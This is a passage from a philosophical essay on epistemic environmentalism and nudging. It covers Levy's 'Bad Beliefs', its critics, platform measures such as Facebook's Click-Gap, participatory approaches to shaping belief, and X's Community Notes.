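| | As epistemic paternalism | As pollution control |
|---|---|---|
| Reason offered | Users will have more accurate beliefs | Fewer people will suffer from other people's false beliefs |
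| Who must be convinced | The users whose beliefs Facebook hopes to improve | The people at risk, and anyone who regulates on their behalf |
| Evidence needed | Users became better informed | Harm to others fell |
| What users see | The new order of posts | The same new order |
| Who decided | Facebook | Facebook |
| Who can appeal | Only those whom Facebook allows to | Only those whom Facebook allows to |

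If Facebook has good evidence that false stories about vaccines lead to measles outbreaks, pollution control may well be the more accurate description of Click-Gap, which would then probably pass de Marneffe's test. The rule does not distinguish between pages about vaccines and pages about slimming, so preventing harm to others might justify the whole rule, and any benefit to people reading about slimming would be incidental. But if Facebook applied Click-Gap only to slimming tips, then whatever it called the measure, it would struggle to identify anyone it was protecting other than the readers.

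The lower half of the table shows that redescribing a change can do little for a user who dislikes it. Parry and colleagues distinguish three views of what is wrong with paternalism. It may fail to make people better off, it may insult them by implying that they run their lives badly, or it may make decisions for them that they have the authority to make themselves. Calling Click-Gap pollution control could remove the insult, since Facebook would no longer be saying anything about its users' judgement. But it would not make the measure work better or give Facebook more authority over what people read.

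Calling a measure environmental can even make it harder to discover a mistake. If Facebook defends Click-Gap as a way of protecting other people, researchers will look for changes in vaccination rates and may never ask whether the users themselves became better informed.

### The inevitability argument

Defenders of environmental measures can also reply that some influence is unavoidable, whatever the measure is called. A canteen has to put some food at eye level and a feed has to put some post at the top, and whatever is put there will influence people. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudges, conclude that paternalistic design is inevitable. If so, there seems to be little point in objecting to it.

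Buzzell thinks that calling paternalism inevitable because every menu has some influence confuses influence with paternalism. A school may arrange its menu to encourage healthy eating, and a restaurant may arrange its menu to increase profits. Both menus influence what people order, but only the school is trying to benefit them, so a menu can influence people without being paternalistic.

Wilson argues more carefully that people can choose to walk to work only if someone has provided pavements and street lights. A government that builds neither makes walking difficult, so it has not left its citizens free to decide how much exercise matters to them. Similarly, if a platform leaves alone a feed that ranks posts by clicks, the feed still favours some beliefs over others, and the platform is responsible for that result too.

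This shows that doing nothing is not neutral, but not that every alternative is equally acceptable. People's surroundings always influence them, but that does not by itself justify influencing someone deliberately.

A list of clinics can illustrate the distinction between unavoidable influence and deliberate steering. A health service lists its clinics alphabetically, so more patients choose the Abbey Clinic than the York Clinic. Some clinic had to come first, and nobody chose alphabetical order to send patients to the Abbey. Now suppose an official moves the York to the top because she thinks patients ought to prefer it. Patients see a list either way, and the influence may be equally strong. But the official chose this order for its effect on patients, and they can fairly ask her why.

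She may have an excellent answer, such as the York's lower rate of infections. Most patients choosing a clinic want to avoid infections, so she would be helping them get what they want. If she had moved the York because she disapproved of the treatments at the Abbey, she would be steering patients towards her own goal. The inevitability argument applies equally to both reasons, since some clinic has to come first either way.

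The distinction becomes less clear once people know what an arrangement does. If the health service discovers that listing clinics alphabetically sends patients to the worst one and keeps the list as it is, it can no longer call the result an accident. Large platforms constantly run experiments on their own rankings, so they know a lot about the effects. They owe their users a reason for the order they choose, even if that order is based on clicks.

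### Objections that do not depend on paternalism

A measure can escape the charge of paternalism and still be a mistake. Click-Gap measures how widely people read a site outside Facebook, which is only loosely related to the site's accuracy. A village newspaper whose readers all find it through a local Facebook group would have a large gap even if its reporting were accurate, while a famous newspaper with a false story on its front page would not. Someone can object to this without claiming that Facebook is treating users like children, so showing that it isn't would not answer the objection.

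It also does not settle who should have so much power. Castro and colleagues ask whether anyone *could* reasonably reject a change, but in practice Facebook answers that question about its own conduct. Before introducing Click-Gap, Facebook had altered hundreds of thousands of people's feeds to see how their moods would change. In both cases it rearranged posts without asking anyone. Click-Gap was better largely because of Facebook's reason for doing it, which users had no way to check. Giving users a say in such decisions might help.

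In 2002 Childress and nine other authors listed five conditions that a public health measure must meet to override individual liberty. It must be effective, proportionate and necessary, it must infringe liberty as little as possible, and officials must justify it in public. Grill thinks such lists can be too strict, since they may rule out a policy merely because a milder but less effective one exists. But requiring public justification seems right even for measures that are not paternalistic, and an official who gives the public a reason that isn't the real one fails that requirement even if the measure is good.

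Dissenters may also object that a measure is unfair. Grill imagines a ban on a dangerous drug popular with a minority, while a more dangerous drug the majority enjoys remains legal. The ban may improve the minority's health and still be unfair to them. A platform would be open to the same criticism if it demoted herbalists' pages but left equally misleading advertisements for vitamin pills near the top because more of its users liked them or because the manufacturers paid.

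Counting supporters will not always reveal this kind of unfairness. In another of Grill's examples, a Spartan commander wants to stop his warriors from lounging in a shady courtyard in the afternoons. If he did, 81 per cent of them would walk the fields instead of training more, but they like the spirit of the plan and would welcome it. The other 19 per cent can bear the training only because they spend those afternoons together, sharing their troubles. Grill thinks it would be wrong to say that the warriors as a group welcome the ban, since the majority gain next to nothing and the minority lose a great deal. An online equivalent might be a forum where people with a poorly understood illness compare remedies, some of them useless. Most users of the platform would never notice if the forum disappeared from their search results, and if asked, they would probably say they favoured cleaner results.

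## Does shaping the environment bypass people's reasoning?

If a platform demotes the measles page to protect other people's children, its readers can't easily complain of paternalism, but they may still object to the method. Suppose the demotion works only because people click on whatever is near the top. The platform has then steered its readers without giving them a reason. Most people would rather be given one, and this objection applies whether the platform acts for its readers' good or for other people's.

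Critics often say that nudges bypass people's capacity to reason. Levy has to answer them because he wants to change the cues that shape belief as well as remove fake ones, and he admits that having to advocate large-scale manipulation would be a serious drawback of his project. He defends autonomy, even though much of *Bad Beliefs* argues that people think badly on their own. He says that people usually know their own values better than others do, and that they have a right to make their own mistakes when the risk falls mainly on them. So he needs to show that a nudge can change someone's mind without bypassing their reasoning.

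### Nudges as advice

The argument in his sixth chapter has four steps:

- Someone who sets a default, lists an option first or gives it a prominent place implicitly recommends it.
- A recommendation is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good one's evidence or reasoning is.
- Giving evidence the weight it deserves is reasoning.
- So people who follow nudges of this kind are using their reason.

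A standard example of higher-order evidence is a disagreement over a restaurant bill. Two friends divide the bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The disagreement gives both of them a reason to be less confident, even though it doesn't show either of them where a sum went wrong. Levy uses the term more widely than most philosophers, to include recommendations even when the person following them has no evidence of their own. In a reply to critics, Levy explains that this person still learns something about the recommender's evidence.

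A new employee who finds a pension form already filled in will probably assume that somebody sensible chose the figure. Levy says that readers would think a form's designer incompetent if the default were to save 98 per cent of a $60,000 salary, which suggests that people expect defaults to be reasonable. He also cites experiments in which people took defaults to reflect expert opinion.

Many psychologists think it irrational to follow a nudge, because the nudge leaves the options unchanged. Levy replies that all advice does too. A friend who recommends a restaurant doesn't improve its food, yet nobody thinks it irrational to go where she suggests. People don't follow such tips blindly, and will probably ignore hers if the restaurant has just failed a health inspection. Nudges have more effect on people who are tired or distracted, which some researchers take as a sign of mental laziness.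 Levy can explain this finding too, because anyone too tired to work out an answer has good reason to rely on advice.

If he is right, many opponents of nudging are mistaken, because leaving a misleading default in place gives people bad advice when they could have had honest advice. But sometimes we can avoid giving advice at all. In Ohio's 1992 election, the order of names on the ballot rotated from precinct to precinct, according to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*. Rotation spreads the advantage of coming first among the candidates without recommending any of them.

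### The order of names on a ballot

In California city council and school board elections, Meredith and Salant (2012) found that candidates listed first won office between four and five percentage points more often than they would have if ballot order made no difference. Most places set the order by lot or a similar method, so it doesn't indicate a candidate's quality. The philosopher John Doris therefore treats the effect of ballot order as a prime example of a "deeply unintelligent" influence on choice.

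Levy answers that people constantly use order to show importance. A news programme begins with its main story, and someone listing the best restaurants in town will probably start with a favourite. Voters may read a ballot in the same way. Levy knows of no direct evidence that they do, but he finds indirect support in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* (Pasek, Schneider, Krosnick and colleagues, 2014), which studied 402 candidates in 76 statewide elections in California. He reads it as showing that order influences only voters who know little about the candidates or have no real preference between them. *Moderators of Candidate Name‐Order Effects in Elections*, an experiment with two invented candidates, also found a stronger effect when participants had less information.

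This is what we would expect if coming first were a weak recommendation. Suppose it multiplies the odds that a candidate is the better one by 1.2. A voter who was 50 per cent confident in her would go to about 55 and vote for her. A voter who was 90 per cent confident would go to about 92, and one who was 10 per cent confident would go to about 12, so neither would vote differently.

The problem for Levy is that any weak influence would produce the same pattern, whether or not it gave voters a reason. Someone with no preference might tick the top name simply because they reach it first. The researcher Jon Krosnick suggests something similar in Ohio State University's *New research shows candidate name order will matter in California recall election*, where he says that voters who find several candidates equally appealing "may simply default" to the first.

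Krosnick also points out that ballot order mattered in the 2000 presidential election, despite party labels and heavy publicity. MIT Election Lab reports that in California, being listed first instead of last raised George W. Bush's share of the vote by almost 10 percentage points, compared with just under two points on the types of ballot used in other states. Those voters had plenty of information, so Levy overstated the point when he later wrote that order matters only to voters with "nothing else to go on", although undecided voters still fit the version in his book.

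Laziness doesn't explain everything either. In a simple version of that account, voters go down the list and stop at the first acceptable name, but Meredith and Salant found that standard models of this kind could not fully explain their results. So the voting studies are compatible with Levy's account but don't support it much over its rivals.

### A scan that somebody has already ordered

In Levy's other main example, researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked one group whether they would order a CT scan. According to Levy, 54 per cent said they would. Another group read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that nobody had carried it out yet, and 71 per cent of them kept the order.

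The researchers thought this showed a bias. In *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists*, Aberegg and Terry (2004) explain that the patient was unlikely to have a blood clot in the lungs. The full report, *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005), calls further investigation a suboptimal choice and attributes the difference to a preference for leaving things as they are. On this view, an order from the emergency department should have made no difference. Levy thinks it obviously should have. The specialists split almost evenly when they had to decide afresh, which shows that the question was difficult, and in such cases another doctor's judgement is some evidence about what to do.

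Levy is right that a colleague's opinion is relevant. But it may not be what influenced the specialists, because cancelling a scan takes some effort and leaving it alone takes none. Another case in the survey concerned a routine treatment that a hypothetical study had found harmful. Whether the treatment had already begun made no significant difference, as 50 per cent chose it in one version and 55 per cent in the other. Aberegg and Terry concluded that the existing state of affairs has no separate effect once we allow for the difference between acting and doing nothing. That seems to support inertia rather than advice as the explanation, since a colleague who starts a treatment has presumably recommended it. However, these doctors also knew about the study, and Levy would expect good evidence to outweigh a colleague's implicit advice.

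The survey was also small. Only 125 of the 500 specialists replied, which left about 60 in each group, and the difference over the scan was barely significant (p = 0.048). A better experiment would tell another group that a computer had automatically ordered the scan for every patient with chest pain. If that group kept the scan just as often, inertia would be the likelier explanation.

### A default picked at random

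In a commentary on *Bad Beliefs*, the philosopher Stephen Gadsby proposes a similar test for defaults: tell people that the default was picked at random. If they stop following it, they were probably treating it as evidence, and if they carry on, they were responding to something else, such as convenience. Gadsby also suggests that employees filling in the pension form may think the default is there to save them time, and that the employer has entered whatever most people would choose. They would then be shocked by a figure of 98 per cent even though they hadn't expected advice.

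Levy is confident that a default would influence people less if they learned it had been chosen at random, though he leaves open whether it should then have no influence at all. He predicts that people will be discerning when the decision matters to them.

The two disagree more sharply about repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, even when fact-checkers have marked it as disputed. Gadsby takes this as a sign that people are not simply deferring to sources they trust. Levy thinks the effect "looks pretty rational", because a claim that keeps turning up is likely to have several sources. Relying on repetition may be sensible in a village, but one person with hundreds of online accounts can repeat a claim hundreds of times, and readers who grow more confident each time are counting the same source repeatedly.

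### Nudges that give no reason

Thomas Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that some nudges give people reasons but denies that this is typical. He is answering an earlier paper of Levy's, but his criticisms apply to the book as well. Defaults often work, he says, because changing them is too much trouble, whatever evidence they might also provide. He gives three examples of nudges that he thinks involve no reasons at all:

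- An official tells people what most of their peers do.
- An adviser describes a choice in terms of what people might lose, because they mind losing a sum more than they value gaining it.
- A campaigner arouses a feeling, such as dislike of a politician, that takes the place of a harder judgement about the politician's fitness for office.

The example about peers is unconvincing, because if most of your neighbours have stopped drinking from a well, you have some reason to wonder about the water. The example about losses is less clear. A surgeon who says that 95 per cent of patients survive an operation may well have a higher opinion of it than one who says that 5 per cent die, so patients can learn something from the wording. But if they are also reacting to the word "die", that part of the effect does not come from the surgeon's implied advice.

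Feelings are the hardest case for Levy to accommodate. Grundmann imagines John, a charismatic party leader who has committed a murder, and followers who ignore overwhelming evidence of his guilt. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, frames the story to make John seem suspicious and releases unflattering pictures of him. One follower, Mia, comes to dislike him and therefore believes he committed the murder.

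Grundmann argues that Mia may now know that John is guilty. On the theory he favours, a true belief is knowledge if the method behind it could not easily have produced a false one. He counts Alicia, who knows the facts and reliably steers people towards them, as part of Mia's method. He admits that both the theory and this way of describing the method are controversial.

Even if Grundmann is right, Mia has reason to complain. Alicia gave her a true belief by making her dislike a man's face, and the same technique could have worked against an innocent man. So a platform can't answer the objection that it bypasses reason merely by showing that its users are now better informed. Grundmann leaves open whether anyone should use nudges this way.

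### Misleading people who reason well

Geoff Keeling has the opposite worry, that a nudge can work through people's reasoning and still fail to respect them. His *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics* (2017) responds to Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world*, which defended "nudges to reason", Levy's term for nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, a correction could come from someone on the reader's own political side, whom the reader is more likely to believe.

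Keeling says that I can deceive you without bypassing your reasoning at all. Suppose you have to choose between A and B, and only two facts are relevant. Knowing either fact alone would give you good reason to choose A, but knowing both would give you good reason to choose B. I tell you only one. You reason faultlessly and choose A, as I intended. A simpler case would be an official who tells patients that more people died at the York Clinic than at the Abbey, but not that the York takes the sickest patients.

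Keeling also imagines a law that requires a newspaper with one political outlook to publish some arguments for another. He thinks this disrespects readers by assuming they could not have made an informed choice of newspaper by themselves. Levy, in *Nudges to reason*, replies that the law deceives nobody and leaves readers free to skip the articles. Levy seems right, although the newspaper's editor might object for a different reason.

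Levy agrees that nudges can threaten autonomy without bypassing reason, but adds that arguments can too, since people also use arguments to deceive. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks nudges are especially suspect. But in agreeing, Levy concedes Keeling's main point that showing a nudge works through reasoning is not enough to show that it respects the person nudged.

This matters most when people make recommendations they know to be unfounded. Suppose the official in charge of the list of clinics doesn't know which clinic is better, but puts the York first because its director is her friend. Patients reasonably take the order as advice and choose the York. On Levy's account they have reasoned well, and the official can steer them because they have. As Schliesser notes in his review of *Bad Beliefs*, people can manipulate cues because others treat them as reasons. If the patients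 stopped following the list once they learned how she had chosen the order, that would be evidence both that they had been reasoning and that she had misled them.

Levy allows for such cases. He mentions fake potholes that councils have painted on roads to slow traffic, and calls such nudges noble lies, defensible only if noble lies are. But he also says that using reliable higher-order evidence to improve beliefs is "maximally respectful" of people's agency, just as giving them arguments is. Keeling's case shows why that is too strong, since reliable evidence can mislead when someone has deliberately left out other evidence. Levy's account better supports the more modest rule that anyone who sets a default or orders a list is giving advice and owes people what any adviser does, including good grounds and no misleading omissions.

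The search platform has grounds for demoting the garlic page if its staff have rated the page carefully. But readers probably don't take a page's position as advice. In the experiment with imitation Reddit feeds, a post's position did not change how trustworthy people thought it was. If the same is true of search results, demotion does little to persuade readers that the page is bad. Most of them never see it, and reason about the pages they do see. This is more like Keeling's case of the missing fact than a friend's recommendation. A label stating that doctors reject the page's advice would come much closer to giving readers a reason.

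### Simpson and Handfield on groupthink

Some of Levy's critics support the policies he favors. Simpson and Handfield, who defend the moderate version of environmentalism, think he has made the view harder to accept by tying it to an implausible theory of rational deference. They argue that he cannot separate good deference from groupthink without relying on critical thinking, whose importance he plays down.

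Simpson and Handfield take one of their examples from Levy's book, in which nineteenth-century colonial explorers ignored indigenous people's knowledge of what to eat, even though it could have saved their lives. Levy concludes that the explorers should have relied more on others. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers already relied on others for a great deal, including navigation. The explorers' mistake was to trust only their own group. People who believe that the earth is a few thousand years old because their community's preachers say so may be making the same mistake.

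Levy thinks laypeople should rely on the usual signs of expertise, since they can seldom judge how well an expert is handling the evidence. That does not help when two people with those signs disagree. Simpson and Handfield imagine someone who follows a clever and respected cult leader. The leader has predicted the date the world will end, and when it passes, says the end will come in another twelve months. Another apparently credible person tells the follower that this is a cult. The follower may be unable to check the leader's astronomy, and the leader is still respected, but the follower can see that the story doesn't make sense. Simpson and Handfield think people make such judgements fairly often, and that Levy undervalues this kind of critical thinking.

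In his reply, Levy says that before people defer to a speaker, they automatically consider whether the speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead them and is making a plausible claim. He argues that deference is rational because it responds to evidence, not because it usually succeeds, and that it would still be rational if the evidence were misleading. For most of history, patients who followed their doctors' advice were often no better off, but it was still reasonable for them to trust their doctors.

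In discussing the cult, he warns against a general rule of distrusting anyone who seems to be making excuses after the event. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of this, claiming that they switched to "climate change" when cold weather made "global warming" look wrong. A layperson who thinks they have caught the experts out should usually suspect their own judgement first, and consult other people with relevant expertise.

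This is good advice about climate science, but it would not help the follower much, because both the leader and the critic seem to be experts. Elsewhere Levy accepts that people in a reliable network are lucky, since people in an unreliable one would have an equally convincing story about why their sources deserve trust. So he can explain how groupthink differs from good deference, but he gives ordinary people only limited help in telling which one they are engaged in. This problem is less damaging for an epistemic environmentalist than for most philosophers, because it is also a reason to improve the networks.

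### Who builds the environment?

Simpson and Handfield also argue that the people who draw up something like Levy's list of journals need critical skills themselves. These reviewers have to look at track records, methods and conflicts of interest, often in fields where they are not experts, so they cannot simply defer to recognised authorities.

An obvious defence is that most of us should defer, while those in charge of the environment should be critical. Simpson and Handfield like this division of labour but think Levy's theory cannot support it, because if being a recognised authority is enough to make someone worth believing, reviewers should defer too.

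They compare the choice between deferring and questioning to a problem in designing learning algorithms, which is how to balance using what has already been learned with exploring alternatives. How much one person should explore depends on what everybody else is doing. In a group of 100, if 99 members copy one another, the remaining member can help most by testing something new, but if the 99 are running their own tests, that member may do better to learn from their results. A healthy community therefore needs some people who question what the rest accept.

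Levy agrees that communities need a mixture. He holds that "good dissent is local dissent", meaning that experts should be willing to disagree within their own narrow field and defer almost everywhere else. This answers part of the objection, since a cardiologist can question other cardiologists. But a committee drawing up a list of illegitimate journals has to cover many fields, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Its members can ask specialists, but they still have to choose which specialists to ask and notice when one of them has an interest in the answer.

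Simpson and Handfield are therefore right that the people who build a good environment need general critical skills. Levy could accept this and keep most of his view. He doubts that training the whole public would achieve much, but a committee of twenty people could be highly trained at little cost.

### How much depends on Levy's theory?

Most of the environmental programme can be defended without claiming that nudges give people reasons, even if every default works by inertia. A ban on advertisements disguised as journals changes what publishers may do, and readers who then trust a real journal are using their judgement in the ordinary way. The same is true of publishing failed replications and requiring researchers to register their methods in advance.

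The programme also doesn't depend on Levy's claim that most people with false beliefs are reasoning well. Simpson and Handfield argue that people will always rely heavily on the authorities around them, so making sure those authorities are sound is efficient. That would be true even if many of these people were careless. Levy's theory matters more to his claim that training can achieve very little, but the trials are better evidence about that than any theory of rationality.

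The theory matters most where environmentalists want to influence readers by changing how information is presented. Levy thinks broadcasters should not give two experts equal time when nearly all other experts agree with one of them, because viewers would infer that experts are evenly split. This is persuasive, since viewers do seem likely to infer that, and a broadcaster that changes the arrangement is correcting a false impression. Elsewhere, he suggests that the same reasoning may support refusing some speakers a platform, since audiences take an invitation as a sign that a speaker is worth hearing. This is less persuasive, because the refusal also keeps the speaker's arguments from the audience, and an organiser could correct the impression by explaining the invitation.

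If a measure works mainly through inertia or inattention, its defenders need some other justification. They might show that it prevents serious harm to other people, or that anyone who objects can easily avoid it. These may be good reasons to demote the measles page, but they would not make the demotion advice.

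## Who should have a say in shaping the environment?

Even if Levy is right that putting something in a prominent place amounts to advice, readers could still complain that they had no part in choosing the adviser. The philosopher Eve Kitsik, in *Epistemic Environmentalism and Autonomy*, thinks this complaint may hold even if nudges never bypass anyone's reasoning. People who arrange the advice without consulting or telling those who receive it may still have too much control over what the recipients believe. Kitsik thinks this is one of three ways environmental design can fail to respect epistemic autonomy. She uses "autonomy" to mean governing one's own beliefs, which is compatible with relying thoughtfully on others.

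### A right, an ideal and a duty

Autonomy as a right means that other people should not govern your beliefs for you. It protects you from excessive deliberate shaping, even by people who mean well and get good results. It does not entitle you to surroundings that leave your thinking untouched, which Kitsik calls an absurd demand. Kitsik's main examples concern language. Campaigners who want to change a word's meaning might lobby newspapers over their editorial policies, or get influential people to use the word in the new way, instead of telling the public why the new meaning is better.

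Autonomy as an ideal is an achievement that requires both the desire and the ability to govern one's beliefs well. Kitsik regards it as part of a good life. People in a very well-kept environment might acquire true beliefs without weighing their sources, and they would lack this autonomy. The philosopher Robin McKenna doubts that autonomy matters more than having true beliefs about things important to us. McKenna is surely right in the case of someone deciding whether to stop taking blood pressure tablets, but most decisions are less urgent.

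When autonomy is understood as a duty, people owe it to their community. Kitsik takes the idea from William Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which holds that everyone, not only leaders and scholars, must guard their beliefs carefully. One of her examples is Joe Goldberg, from the novel *You*, who has absorbed bad ideas about love without questioning them. He stalks women and kills people who get in his way. Kitsik does not accept that he is a blameless victim of the language around him.

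Levy comes close to the opposite view. In his reply to critics, he says it is "not far from the truth" that beliefs happen to people. On his account, people can only direct their attention and gather evidence, and their existing beliefs cause them to do even that. He sees it as an advantage that his view makes people hard to blame. But the same reasoning would apply to scientists, publishers and anyone else who looks after the environment, and Levy still asks them to do better. If it makes sense to ask this of them, it also makes sense to ask it of readers, though readers may have less influence.

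A measure can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose a platform secretly added well-argued opposing articles to people's feeds to give them practice in weighing evidence. If this worked, it would bring them closer to the ideal, but the platform would have ignored their right. If the members of a forum all agreed to hire a checker to remove every false post before anyone saw it, they would respect one another's right but might lose the habit of checking for themselves. If they then passed on rumours from elsewhere to their neighbours, they would also fail in their duty. A voluntary evening class in judging sources would respect everyone's right and bring those who enjoy it closer to the ideal, but the people most careless about what they repeat probably wouldn't attend.

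### A vase in bubble wrap

Daniella Meehan (2024) also raises the worry about the ideal in *Epistemic Vices in a Non-Ideal World*, where she objects to improving a flatmate's news on his behalf. She compares the flatmate, Harry, to a glass vase in bubble wrap, which is protected from breaking but as fragile as ever. The newspaper discount and the neutral news programmes likewise leave Harry closed-minded, and he will probably go back to his old sources when you move out. The nudges affect his beliefs for the time being, but closed-mindedness is a settled trait with roots in his psychology and social surroundings.

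Meehan also thinks that people who are always nudged towards the right answer may become intellectually lazy, because abilities weaken when people don't use them. She borrows an example from the philosopher Evan Riley, in which a student cannot decide what to study and an adviser keeps nudging the student towards a suitable course. The choice may turn out well, but the student has lost a chance to practise making a difficult decision.

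Fratantonio similarly concludes that strong paternalistic measures may correct mistakes and even give people knowledge, but that there is reason to doubt they make anyone a better inquirer overall. She adds that a satisfying answer depends partly on empirical findings. The comparison with muscles also needs empirical support, since people who trust their water company do not obviously become careless about everything else they drink.

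A vaccination policy that Meehan discusses helps show what is right about her objection and how an environmentalist can reply. Michigan required parents to attend a session about vaccines at the local health department before they could exempt their children from vaccination. Compared with 2014, exemptions fell by 39 per cent statewide and by 60 per cent in the Detroit area. Some parents may have changed their minds at the session. Others probably found it easier to go to the doctor than to the class, and the policy is also known as the Inconvenience Model. Those parents may be as dogmatic as before, and might refuse the next vaccine if refusing took no effort. But if more children were vaccinated, their classmates were safer, whether or not the parents' characters had improved.

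The environmentalist can therefore say that people's failures to look after their own beliefs harm others, so nobody should wait for everyone to become an exemplary thinker before improving the environment. Kitsik accepts this, but warns designers against expecting so little of people that the designers end up doing all the work of looking after people's beliefs. The environmentalist's argument justifies protecting people but doesn't show that protection is enough, and an environmentalist who relies on it has to keep protecting them indefinitely.

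Meehan's objection applies more to nudges than to environmentalism as a whole. She thinks that social structures help to create and sustain bad habits of thought, and that changing those structures will take much stronger measures than nudging. These structures are part of the environment, so some environmental changes may improve how people think. Levy similarly suggests that rewarding conscientiousness would achieve more than trying to instil it directly. For instance, a university that promoted researchers for admitting their errors might end up with more honest researchers as well as better journals.

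### Changing the landscape together

Kitsik's own proposal, which she calls participatory environmentalism, is that people should help shape the environment that shapes them. This goes further than choosing better surroundings, as someone does by unfollowing a dishonest account. It involves changing the environment itself, for example by joining other users to change how a platform works.

Kitsik explains how this can count as governing one's own beliefs. People cannot simply decide what a word will bring to mind, and even those who carefully define a term for their own use often find that its everyday meaning still guides their thinking. But these associations come largely from how other people talk, which a person can try to influence. If the shared usage changes, the word's automatic associations change too, including for the people who argued for the change.

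In a group of men talking in a pub, one might say that "sexual harassment" can only mean something a boss does to an employee at work. Someone who accepts this definition may see a man follow a woman down the street, shouting at her, and think he is merely rude. Another of the group could ask why the term should apply only at work. The first might answer, as some critics of wider definitions do, that a term which covers too much no longer tells people when to react strongly. Whoever wins the argument, they have all had to think about a word that affects how they see other people. Kitsik believes such discussions respect autonomy in all three senses, because people are exchanging reasons, practising self-government and doing their share of a common task.

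One man in a pub, however, has almost no influence over the English language. Kitsik replies that people can govern their beliefs with the help of others, and that the duty requires only a reasonable effort. This is a good answer about the duty, since people can do their share of a job even if the job fails. It is less convincing about control. A smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes is still governing herself, because the friend does what she asked. Other speakers of a language may do the opposite of what one speaker wants. Participation can give someone real influence among five friends, but hardly any in a country of 80 million people.

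Another difficulty is that experts may know better. Kitsik answers that ordinary people often know something relevant. For example, people who have never thought much about disability know what it is like to be unsure of the accepted words and afraid of causing offence, and specialists may not know this. They can also say whether a new term confuses them. Even if wide participation makes the result worse, Kitsik thinks the gain in autonomy may be worth it, partly because people who argue about a word come to understand why one meaning is better than another.

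This is plausible for everyday words, whose best meaning depends partly on what people want them for, but much less so for blood pressure. Kitsik does not recommend a public debate on the concepts of quantum physics, and doubts that full participation would suit beliefs about climate change. She leaves open exactly why self-government should matter more for social attitudes than for climate science. Part of the reason may be that discussion cannot change how garlic affects the arteries. But readers are as well placed as any doctor to say whether they would rather have a bad page labelled or demoted. So experts could assess pages while the public helps decide what the platform should do with those that fail.

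Participation offers least to a minority that takes part and loses. Kitsik says that participants respect everyone's right because they aim mainly to govern their own beliefs and rely on argument instead of social pressure. Their aims make little difference to the people they fail to persuade. If most speakers adopt the wider meaning of harassment, the rest will hear it every day, and on Kitsik's own account they will struggle to keep a private meaning. Unlike the readers of the garlic page, they had a say, but other people have still shaped their linguistic environment against their wishes, even if those people relied only on argument.

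### Who designs the nudges?

In a 2023 commentary on *Bad Beliefs*, Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi apply a similar idea to nudges, arguing that they must be transparent as well as free of manipulation. People find it hard to resist a nudge they don't know about, and cannot judge whether it promotes what they consider good. Iizuka and Kobayashi therefore want the public to help control the system of nudges. They also want more people to take part in science, and regard the exclusion of some groups from it as a form of epistemic pollution.

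Levy doubts that transparency is a special problem for nudges. He says it is often good to explain the purpose of a recommendation, but the context frequently makes the purpose clear. People understand, for example, that a default pension contribution is meant to balance their income now against their income in retirement. He is probably right about pensions, but a reader who sees a page ranked third cannot tell whether it is there because it is accurate, because people click on it or because somebody paid.

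He concedes that he neglected who should design nudges. People may reasonably suspect that a nudge serves some other group's interests, so he wants a more varied group of designers and more consultation. He also accepts that communities have good reason to distrust institutions that do not take their testimony seriously. Kitsik points out that under Iizuka and Kobayashi's scheme, specialists would still design the environment and would only bring the public into the process. That may be the most anyone can manage for medical information, but the public would still not be governing itself.

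Consulting people also has a practical advantage, apart from anyone's rights. Robert Mark Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines that you overhear a woman in a library asking for books on the Vietnam War. You know that one of the books is unreliable, so you hide it in your bag until she leaves. This may help her, but people's interests change as they read, and hers might turn to the battles her father fought in or to war photography. The unreliable book could have been a good introduction to one of those topics, and you would have known if you had asked her. Simpson adds that even when people ought to take an interest in something, such as Covid-19, it is unclear how much of their limited time it deserves.

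A platform cannot talk in person with each of a billion users, so it needs a more organised way of involving them if it wants to know what they would accept.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts through a programme called Community Notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, describes how it works. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. If enough raters with different political perspectives agree that a note is helpful, it appears under the post, which stays up.

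Raters tend to favour notes by people on their own side, so X uses what it calls a bridging algorithm. According to Mohammadi et al. (2026), the algorithm places raters along a spectrum of opinion based on their past ratings and checks for agreement across that spectrum.

A simplified example shows why this helps a minority. Suppose 80 raters lean one way and 20 the other, and all of the 80 but none of the 20 find a note helpful. In an ordinary vote, the note would have 80 per cent support. If each camp counts equally, it scores only 50 per cent, the average of 100 and 0. A second note that 70 per cent of each camp finds helpful scores 70 per cent either way. The bridging method would therefore favour the second note, which has support on both sides, even though the first would win an ordinary vote.

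This is a better safeguard against majorities than Kitsik's appeal to the participants' aims. But it protects only groups defined by their position on the spectrum. People with a rare illness, whose opinions on remedies have nothing to do with their politics, may be outvoted in both camps. The method also lets either camp block an accurate note it dislikes.

More than 90 per cent of notes were never published, according to an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in Fortune (2025). Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from over 100 in 2022, but a false story can spread within hours. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that the share of notes published fell from a peak of 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. The low publication rate matters for participation as well as for readers. *Threats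 to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that people write more notes after X publishes one of theirs. Indicator put the effect at 5 per cent for a first note, which is small, but most contributors never have a note published.

Notes that do appear can have a respectable effect, even though they leave the original post up for everyone to read. INFORMS's *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* compares posts whose notes just reached the score needed for publication with posts whose notes just missed it. It reports that a public note changed what people chose to do with their misleading posts, although nobody forced them to act.

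However, the people who take part are not typical users. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined the public record from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings. This minority was also substantially more polarised than other contributors, and selective about what it rated. Other users can request a note, but contributors decide which requests to answer. *Request a Note* (2026), a study of 98,685 requested posts, found that contributors neglected the political content that requesters emphasised. So a few very active contributors can still shape most people's environment, even when the programme is open to almost everyone.

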